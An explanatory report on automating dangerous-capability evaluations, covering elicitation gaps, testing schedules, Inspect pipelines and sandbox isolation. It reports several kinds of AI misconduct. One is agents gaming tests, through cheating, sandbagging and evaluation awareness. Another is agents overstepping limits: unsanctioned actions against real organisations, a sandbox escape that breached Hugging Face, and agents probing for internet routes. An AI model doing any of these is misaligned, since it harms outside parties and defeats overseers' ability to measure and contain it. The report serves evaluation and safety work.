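# Automating dangerous-capability evaluations so that AI models can be tested more often

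## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and which parts take human work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, or operating for long stretches outside human control. Evaluators call the model under test the target model. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run them, sometimes before a model's release. The results inform decisions about safeguards and release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the developers that have published safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those frameworks are based on capability thresholds,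 which are levels of capability at which a developer (or, in some places, a law) requires further safeguards or a decision.

A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a given way, whereas a capability evaluation measures what it can do. A chatbot that refuses every request for malware would do well on a propensity evaluation, but its refusals are very little evidence of whether it can write malware. A user might get round them with a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safeguards) or by training the model a little further, and any skill it has would still be there. Some developers therefore keep test-only versions of their models with reduced safety restrictions, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among good practices.

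The Forum describes three common kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged, mostly using automated benchmarks, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think currently holds attackers back, such as the laboratory technique novices would need to work with pathogens. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. A threat simulation acts out a long stretch of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for pathogen engineering, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that they are feasible for every model. Cyberattacks are easier to simulate because an AI agent needs a network to attack but no human volunteers.

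### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which gives the tasks, the number of attempts and the scores from its tests of a model made by the American developer Anthropic. The nearest thing to an official guide to the order of the work around such tests is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The Network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States. The guide's steps are to set an objective, choose tests, design the protocol, run elicitation experiments, write the code, run the evaluation and debug it. It leaves out a good deal, including tests of agents (models that use tools and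 act over many steps), the building of new tests, and the interpretation of results. So it gives the least guidance on the parts of a cyber evaluation that need the most expertise. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm to whom. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its threat models from an actor, a means of harm and a target. In its worked example, a person without technical expertise uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Specialists develop these threat models. Detailed ones often require highly sensitive information about attackers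 and their methods, as the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* noted in October 2024, and this limits who can develop them.

Nobody can let a model loose on a real power grid, so evaluators choose proxy tasks, feasible exercises that should predict the capability they care about. The Institute used two sorts on Mythos Preview. In a capture-the-flag challenge the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range is much larger. The Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. (Human times of this kind also underlie a common yardstick, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.)

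Building tasks like these takes more human labour than any other part of the work for which there is even a rough figure. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute said its evaluation suites, across all the risks it covers, had taken its team "thousands of hours". An evaluator can reuse a task on model after model, but only until saturation, when models score so high that evaluators can no longer use the test to tell them apart. No model could complete the Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that cyber tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and that these harder tests are significantly more complex and expensive to build.

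Engineers then prepare two pieces of software. One is the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows why this is needed, listing an incident in 2026 in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The other is the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original evaluation on The Last Ones used a standard design in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, with access to the attack tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Most of this software can be reused from one model to the next. The Institute writes its tests in Inspect,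 its own open-source framework, which handles the prompting, tool calls and grading.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give through prompts, tools, scaffolds, more compute or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). At least part of this work has to be redone for each new model, because a prompt or tool set-up that suits one model may hamper another. A researcher tries a configuration, looks at the failures, changes something and tries again. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until evaluators see no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Tuning can inflate a score if the researcher tunes on the same tasks that supply the final score, so evaluators hold out some tasks from elicitation and use them only for the final measurement. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five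 items for first exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement.

The runs themselves need almost no human work. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. It ends when the model finishes or uses up its token budget, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it may read and write. Mythos Preview made ten runs on The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion in total. It completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The AI Security Institute plotted steps completed against tokens spent. This gives a capability curve, which shows how measured performance changes with the compute allowed, rather than a single score. The curve for Mythos Preview was still rising at 100 million tokens.

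Grading was also automatic, or nearly so. Software can check whether a model has captured a flag, and the range groups its 32 steps into nine milestones that mark progress. An autograder is any program or language model that scores a run without a human. Autograders for open-ended questions, such as those on biology, still need human work. Domain experts write a rubric, a language model applies it, and the evaluators calibrate its scores against those of human experts.

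A score can be wrong even when the grader works perfectly, so someone has to check the transcript, the full record of a run with the model's messages, tool calls and results. The score is too low if the model misread an instruction or refused halfway, and too high if it found a solution file that an engineer left in the environment by mistake. Inflated scores of this kind are common, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Transcripts can also contain signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Few evaluators can read such long transcripts in full, so they use scanners, automated checks that search for a given fault or behaviour. The Network wants the scanners' output compared with human labels on a sample.

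Interpreting the results is the hardest part to do without people. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute did not conclude that the model is poor at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections of the range. The Institute was also cautious about the range that the model did complete. It concluded that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

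Someone must then compare such a finding with a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the most challenging parts of an assessment, because it requires judging from a technical metric how much easier a real attack has become. AI companies often separate the people who make the final decision from those who ran the tests, to keep project pressure off the testers. The AI Security Institute described a preregistration practice in which its staff document and approve the methods, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

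Published durations mostly cover whole rounds of testing rather than single steps. In 2024 the Institute set out three tiers of testing, which it described as an ideal end state and a work in progress. Light, automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. Standard testing, with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing, takes one to two weeks. The most intensive tier, with full expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model by hand) and sometimes studies of human participants, can take several weeks. These figures are two years old, and token budgets have grown since. Quality assurance and reporting take up perhaps half or more of the calendar time in the light tier, where machines do nearly all the testing, and faster runs would not shorten that part.

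### Why a low score depends on elicitation

Once someone has ruled out cheating, a high score is fairly easy to interpret, because the model completed the tasks. A low score is harder to interpret because it could mean that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but it also has other possible explanations, none of which are reassuring.

Goemans and colleagues work through the logic of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. They use an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Their example of a threshold is that the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that apprentices solve 40% of a task suite and the model solves 20%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold.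 Six weeks later an outsider builds a better scaffold, and the same model solves 50%. The safety claim was therefore false, even though the first measurement was accurate. The 30-point difference is the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and what better elicitation would have reached.

Such a gap can arise because evaluators did not try hard enough or because the model is sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming on the test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical for the models of that time. They proposed fine-tuning as a source of evidence against both explanations, since a model that still fails after training on good demonstrations probably lacks the skill. But they acknowledged that a state attacker may have better training data than the evaluator, so they recommended setting thresholds conservatively enough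 that some improvement after the test would not make the model dangerous.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model. Modest effort may be enough for an attacker who will use public tools and a well-known jailbreak, but for a well-resourced state the evaluator has to work near the state of the art. Evaluators can't directly observe the gap between the performance they elicit and what the attacker could elicit. If trying harder brings little improvement, that is evidence that the gap is small, but only for the methods tried, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that there are many ways to improve a model's performance after training. In 2024 the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the ceiling a well-motivated actor could reach. New techniques also keep appearing after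 a model's release, so a low score goes out of date even if the model doesn't change.

### Two meanings of "automated evaluation"

The Network defines an automated evaluation as one where scoring happens "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". This is the usual sense of the term, and such tests are common. They include multiple-choice biology quizzes and capture-the-flag challenges. The capture-the-flag tests of Mythos Preview count as automated under this definition, although people built the tasks and wrote up the results.

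In the newer, much stronger sense, AI systems design the test, carry out the elicitation, analyse the transcripts and draft the report. An eliciting agent is an AI system that does the elicitation work on a target model in place of a human researcher. Parts of this are already ordinary practice, since the Network's guidance allows evaluators to use language models to improve prompts and scan transcripts, but a complete evaluation by AI goes much further.

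A developer who calls its tests "fully automated" may mean only that a machine grades the answers, which barely reduces the weeks of skilled work involved. This matters most for frequent testing, because a training run produces many checkpoints (saved versions of a model during or after training). A machine-graded quiz can run on every checkpoint, but no human team could do careful elicitation on all of them. The Network also warns that deciding to automate leads evaluators to favour capabilities that are easy to score by machine, which may not be the ones that matter for harm.

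Automation in the stronger sense raises three questions. First, how much skilled time does it save at each step, given that running the evaluations already took little labour but interpreting the results took more? Second, what errors does it add, given that an eliciting agent that stops too early produces the same low score as a target model that lacks the skill? Third, does it save enough time for evaluators to keep up with models that change within weeks?

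## Deciding how often to test

The simplest schedule is to test a model once, shortly before release, but this leaves long gaps. A developer's own staff may use the model for weeks before the test. After the test, customers connect the model to new tools and outsiders find better ways to prompt it. Evaluators therefore need a rule for what should trigger a test.

A calendar interval is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, because anyone can count the months since the last report, but dates have no connection with what the model can do. Training compute tracks capability more closely, since models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer could therefore promise a new test each time compute grows by some multiple. However, this rule has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company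 improve models more frequently and "sometimes without major new training runs", and a compute trigger would miss such improvements. Testing every checkpoint would catch them, since any gain from training shows up in some checkpoint, but only automated tests are practical to run that often.

Internal use triggers testing because a model can cause harm before release. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) about the risks of developing and testing models internally. Release is still the natural time for the fullest test, because it gives far more people access and is hard to reverse.

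Some triggers for retesting occur after release, without any change to the model itself. The AI Security Institute proposed in 2024 to retest when a developer adds a tool such as web search, lengthens the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or lets customers fine-tune the model. It also proposed retesting after outside advances, such as a new agent framework or a new elicitation method. Testing at fixed intervals is a useful backstop, because someone has to notice these events and many small improvements may add up without any one of them seeming to deserve a test.

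### What frameworks and laws require

Anthropic found its original testing interval hard to keep. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, required evaluations every three months. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that one round in 2024 had finished three days late, which gave its teams time to refine their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Skilled elicitation work limited how often Anthropic could test, and a longer interval was reasonable for a team doing that work by hand.

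The early policy also included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for models that are scaled up after a test. Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose fifth version that year took effect on 8 July, sets a timetable for publishing risk assessments but not for testing. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risks from its models and the safeguards against them as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. A new release does not require its own Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days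 of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Those 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, which may be well after its staff start using the model, so the rule depends on earlier testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review before internal deployment, which is a sensible time for such tests.

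OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) relies on two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated and intended to keep up with frequent model updates, and "deep dives" are rarer, more rigorous assessments led by experts. The framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out.

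OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company is also relying more on monitoring, which can catch some problems between tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests at the internal deployment stage.

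The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind combines automated evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialist teams. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes model evaluations. The newspaper said developers more widely were moving towards testing throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch.

The law mostly works through these company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises two regimes. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment,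 with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Since developers write their own frameworks, they can make promises about testing that are vague and therefore hard to break. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

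Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation that would set firmer rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before starting to train a new frontier model or deploying it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block training as well as release.

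Models change more often than any of the published timetables call for testing. The median model led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute, for about seven weeks. At that pace the lead changes three or four times in six months, and a deep evaluation lasting several weeks takes up much of the time a model leads. The index covers every developer, so this figure matters most to a government institute that tests all developers' models. A single developer has fewer releases to test, but it also has checkpoints that nobody outside the company sees.

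### What a delay costs

A simple calculation shows how far capability can move before evaluators find out. Suppose that capability doubles every D months, that evaluators start a test every T months, and that each result takes R months to arrive. They test a model today. The next test starts in T months and its result arrives R months after that. Until then, the latest result still describes today's model, while capability has grown by a factor of up to

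2^((T + R)/D).

The table uses a doubling time of four months, a round figure close to recent estimates for the time horizon. The last column shows the growth at the average age of the latest result, R + T/2 months.

| Interval between tests (T) | Turnaround (R) | Growth before the next result, at most | Growth at the average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
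| 1 month | 1 month | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 week | 1 month | 1.24 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 1 week | 1.24 times | 1.14 times |

Monthly tests with a one-week turnaround are as good in the worst case as weekly tests with a one-month turnaround, and better on average. If quality assurance and reporting take a month, even continuous testing leaves a 1.19-fold gap.

The first row matches the slowest timetable that Anthropic's policy allows for Risk Reports, with six months between reports and information up to 30 days old at publication. Someone who relied only on those reports could underestimate the company's models by a factor of 3.4. Anthropic's staff will know more, and the extra analyses between reports should narrow the gap for outsiders.

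The formula assumes smooth growth and a constant doubling time, and neither assumption is safe. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That finding describes the pace of development at one company, which isn't quite the same as a doubling time. A wrong guess about the pace of progress matters much less when tests are frequent. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the worst case for six-monthly tests with a one-month turnaround would rise from 3.4 to 11.3 times, while for monthly tests with a one-week turnaround it would rise only from 1.24 to 1.54 times.

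Capability can also jump. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", and a new scaffold can have a similar effect. An estimate that assumes smooth growth is then misleading. If a large jump comes the day after a monthly test, evaluators with a one-week turnaround learn of it about five weeks later, however small the risk looks in the table. Testing each new checkpoint or scaffold, as well as testing on a schedule, would shorten this delay.

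A growth factor does not measure danger. Tripling a capability that is far below a capability threshold may change very little, while a 10% gain just below the threshold could matter a lot. Evaluators can test less often while a model is clearly far from any threshold, provided they have good reason to trust the measurement.

### When the test itself is slow to detect a danger

So far the calculation has assumed that the next test will detect any growth that has occurred. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model without that assumption. They arrange dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and write y_t for the true level that AI systems have reached at time t. A system always fails tests above its true level and may also fail some below it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test has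 detected a danger, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

The quality of the tests enters through a function r(y), the test sensitivity. It gives the rate at which tests detect that a system has reached level y if they have detected nothing more severe. The probability that the evaluators' estimate is no higher than y is then

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

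For a capability threshold y*, the probability that evaluators have noticed that a system has crossed it is 1 − F(y*). This probability therefore depends on how much sensitive testing there is between the threshold and the system's true level.

For example, suppose severity is measured in doublings of capability and r is 2 everywhere (both choices are only for illustration). When a model is half a doubling past the threshold, the chance that evaluators have noticed is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The chance rises to 86% after a full doubling and 95% after one and a half. If capability doubles every four months, the chance reaches 95% six months after the crossing, plus the delay from the testing schedule.

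Running the same suite more often does not change r. If the hardest tasks in a suite are exactly at the threshold, r is zero above it, and even daily tests have no chance of detecting a crossing. Saturated tests have this problem. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators can track steady progress and limit how late they notice a crossing.

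The model helps explain why late detection happens, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate estimate of F will usually be difficult to get. The single scale is also a strong simplification, since the AI Security Institute has found that an AI model's performance can vary greatly even between different areas of cyber work. The model also rules out false alarms by assuming that AI systems always fail tests above their true level, but real evaluators have to deal with AI models that cheat and with faulty graders.

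### False alarms and shared misses

Suppose a test wrongly detects a dangerous capability 5% of the time. Twelve independent tests a year give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^12). The chance rises to 84% if evaluators run separate tests for cyber, biology and autonomy each month, and to 93% if they run a single test every week.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, monthly testing produces 0.6 false alarms a year on average. If each false alarm leads to three weeks of expert work, that is less than two weeks a year, which is tolerable. Weekly testing would use nearly eight. An evaluator who tests monthly could reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5% by cutting the rate for each test to about 0.4%, but a test that raises fewer false alarms will usually miss more real dangers. A missed danger is normally much worse than three wasted weeks, so it makes more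 sense to accept some false alarms and have a quick way to check them.

Repeated testing can also reduce misses, but how much depends on whether the tests fail independently. If a test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time, three independent tests all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all the misses come from one shared flaw, such as a scaffold that doesn't suit the model, all three tests still miss it 30% of the time.

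Most real cases probably lie in between, but closer to the bad case than one might expect. Suppose that a shared flaw defeats every test 20% of the time, and that independent bad luck accounts for the rest of each test's 30% miss rate. Three tests then all miss 20.2% of the time, because repetition removes nearly all the misses caused by bad luck but none of those caused by the shared flaw. If possible, an evaluator should therefore vary the scaffold, the tasks or the team before adding another run of the same test. This is especially important for automated testing, because a program that runs on every checkpoint has the same flaws each time, so a long series of low scores from it can provide little more evidence than a single score.

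### A cheap test at every checkpoint and a deep one after an alarm

Evaluators usually handle these trade-offs by testing in two tiers. An automated suite runs on every checkpoint, and a worrying result triggers a slower evaluation with careful elicitation and expert judgement. OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives fit this pattern, as do the AI Security Institute's three tiers. The Institute moves a model from light to standard testing if a relevant capability rises above the previous state of the art, and to the most intensive tier if the rise is large or a finding is concerning.

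OpenAI went through two such stages with Astra, a model whose cyber capabilities worried the company before release. By early August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a capability threshold in its framework that requires stronger safeguards even during development. After OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, because with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The second stage took between three and four weeks. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI meanwhile kept a significant amount of Astra-related work on hold until it met a tougher security standard. A slow evaluation matters less during such a hold, since capability grows less while training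 and research are paused.

The cheap suite has to raise the alarm well before the model reaches the threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue for safety margins on the ground that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and the delay formula gives a way to estimate how large the margin should be. The cheap suite understates the model's capability by some factor g, the elicitation gap expressed as a ratio. Capability also keeps growing during the total wait W, which includes the interval between cheap tests, their turnaround and the time the deep evaluation takes. For a threshold at level L, the alarm level should therefore be no higher than

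A = L / (g × 2^(W/D)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and that better elicitation would raise the measured horizon by half, so g is 1.5. Evaluators run the cheap suite monthly, get results in a week and need three weeks for a deep evaluation, so W is two months. With a doubling time of four months, the alarm level is about 19 hours. If they ran the cheap suite only every six months, W would be seven months and the alarm level would have to drop to about 8 hours. A model measured at 10 hours would then trigger a deep evaluation that could have waited under monthly testing.

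Both g and D are estimates, and the measured horizon has statistical error, so a cautious evaluator would use pessimistic values for all three. Once a model passes the alarm level, later checkpoints will probably pass it too, so evaluators need a way to reset the alarm after a deep evaluation has cleared the model. They can do this by updating g, because the deep evaluation shows how much careful elicitation added. If g turned out to be 1.2 instead of 1.5, the alarm level in the example could rise from 19 to about 24 hours. The higher level is valid only while the same gap holds, and a new scaffold or a new kind of model would be a reason to return to the wider margin.

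For some thresholds, developers no longer wait for a conclusive test. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Under the company's current policy, the threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company observes "or expects" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before telling investors this, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though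 it called this conclusion uncertain. Using a forecast avoids the delay of waiting for a test, but relies on a trend that may not continue.

The main weakness of testing in tiers is that models the light suite doesn't flag never get a deep evaluation. If the light suite catches 70% of dangerous models and the deep evaluation confirms 90% of those, together they catch 63%, whereas a deep evaluation of every model would catch 90%. The AI Security Institute described how far light tests can replace heavier ones, and where they produce false negatives, as an open question. Evaluators can investigate this by running deep evaluations on a random sample of unflagged models. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if ten such checks found nothing, the share of unflagged models with a dangerous capability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, even assuming the deep evaluations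 miss nothing.

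## Running evaluations unattended and containing the agents under test

To run on every checkpoint, an automated suite must start, finish and save its results unattended. Much of the software for this is already free, including Inspect, a framework the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2024. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook on the infrastructure around Inspect. Evaluation teams had mostly been building this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documenting it.

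The Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers. Evaluate is the framework for defining and scoring tests. Isolate covers containment, which should match the risk of the work. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and lets the organisation audit those calls and control their cost. Run is the platform researchers work on, including its machines, data and computing power. Scale provides supercomputer-sized capacity to host the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

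Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. Sharing the software saves a lot of labour, but a bug in Inspect could distort several evaluators' results at once.

### Starting a batch and repeating it exactly

According to the documentation for AISI's *Inspect*, an evaluation has three main components. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input for the model and a target, such as the right answer or guidance for a grader. The solver produces an answer and can be a single call to the model or a full agent scaffold. The scorer evaluates the result, for instance by comparing text or having another model grade it. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the input would be the briefing, the target would be the flag, and the solver would be an agent with hacking tools.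 The scorer could be a simple text match.

Inspect keeps the choice of target model separate from the task, so an evaluator can run an old task on a new checkpoint by changing one argument. Python code can also start an evaluation, so a developer could have its training system launch the suite whenever it saves a checkpoint. Inspect logs each evaluation, and evaluators can look up individual samples in the log.

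Before a run starts, the pipeline should fix the exact version of every component (version pinning). This includes the model under test, the scaffold, the tools, the sandbox's disk images and any model that grades answers, because a change in any of them can change the score. One of the starter commands in the Inspect documentation uses an Anthropic model name ending in "latest". That is fine for a first try, but a monthly test under such a name could cover a different model each month without anyone noticing.

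The log should record all these versions. The SC Media opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues for such records from the customer's side. If an evaluator discovers three months later that it misconfigured a test, it should be able to tell each customer whether their runs used the faulty configuration.

In cyber tests, a simulated network pinned to one date gradually stops resembling the patched systems that attackers face, so evaluators may need an old version for comparing models and a newer one for judging current danger.

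Long tasks also make parallel runs essential, because a parallel batch takes only as long as its slowest run. AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a hardened company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Ten consecutive runs of those lengths would take more than six days for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost 18 days for GPT-6 Astra.

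Parallel runs compete for the model provider's capacity, and the pipeline has to stay under the provider's request limit. Limiting runs by working time or tokens is fairer than limiting them by elapsed time, because an agent that spends 20 minutes of an hour-long run waiting for a busy server has only 40 minutes to work.

Some runs will break for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a dropped connection. The pipeline should retry these, but not runs in which the model failed the task. If a model solves a task 30% of the time and every failure gets a second attempt, the score rises to 51%.

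Broken runs are a bigger problem for long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has a 2% chance of breaking each hour. A 15.4-hour run would then finish 73% of the time, and a 42.6-hour run only 42% of the time. If the pipeline counted broken runs as failures, two models that always solve the task when nothing breaks would get very different scores if one took 15.4 hours and the other 42.6.

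Discarding broken runs and starting again causes a different error. If successful runs take 15 hours and unsuccessful ones use up a 40-hour allowance, the unsuccessful ones break more often, so more of them are discarded. A model with a true success rate of 50% would then score 62%. It is better to save the state of the agent and its sandbox regularly, so that a broken run can resume where it stopped.

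### Faults that look like a weak model

A tool that stops working while the run carries on is harder to spot than a crash. Suppose eight of the 40 tasks in a suite need a program whose licence expired last week. The agent gets an error message, tries something else and fails. A model that would have solved 60% of the tasks now scores 48%, and looks slightly weaker on a chart of monthly results. The error messages are in the transcripts, but they might go unread if the pipeline runs unattended. Evaluators can catch some of these faults by counting the errors from each tool and comparing the counts with earlier batches.

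Evaluators can catch more faults with a known-answer check before each batch. The pipeline runs a stored solution through the sandbox, tools and scorer that will be used to test the model, and stops if the solution doesn't get full marks. The check should also confirm that an agent that does nothing scores zero.

An older model with a well-established score is also worth running, because a stored solution uses only the tools it needs and a model will try others. This check is noisier. If the old model normally solves 60% of tasks, evaluators could give it 20 and raise an alarm if it solves seven or fewer. With no fault present, the alarm would go off about 2% of the time. If a fault halved the model's success rate, the alarm would go off 77% of the time.

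AISI's *Incident Report*, about a cyber evaluation in July 2026, explains that misconfigured prompts in some runs led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. A stored solution would still have passed, because it doesn't use the prompt. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

The other fault, a misconfigured router in Zero Energy, made a task easier by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, Help Net Security reported. Running a stored solution that follows the intended route can't reveal such a shortcut, because the solution works whether or not the shortcut exists. To find shortcuts, the pipeline has to try connections that should fail and confirm that they do. The same kind of check can show whether a sandbox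 is closed.

### How the sandbox separates the agent from other systems

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes how Inspect keeps an agent away from the machines that run the evaluation. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the target model's commands into it to be executed. AISI acknowledged that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack Inspect through this connection, and said it was considering countermeasures.

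The toolkit distinguishes three kinds of isolation, and a sandbox can be strong in one while having little or none of another. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model has and whether it can execute code at all. Host isolation prevents the model from breaking out of the sandbox into the host machine. Network isolation controls what the model can reach from the sandbox, including the internet.

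Evaluators choose among three plugins based on the task and the risk. Docker Compose manages small groups of containers (lightweight isolated environments) and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes simulates more complex environments, and starts and stops containers automatically as demand changes. Proxmox runs each environment in its own virtual machine, which isolates it more strongly than a container. AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk evaluations. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt these tools.

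When AISI published the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It was also researching defences against models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes. In the summer of 2026, several evaluators learned that agents under test had attacked outside systems. Only one of the cases described below involved breaking out of a sandbox.

### The incidents of 2026

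The break-out happened at OpenAI in July. The company was running models internally without their usual safeguards, assuming the sandbox would contain them. The models escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to SC Media, Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions, and the campaign involved four accounts on four external services.

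OpenAI then cut back the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company set AI agents to attack its own training environments, they found vulnerabilities giving limited internet access in almost every remaining service. This complicates unattended testing, which depends heavily on logging and similar services, because each of them may give a model a route to the internet.

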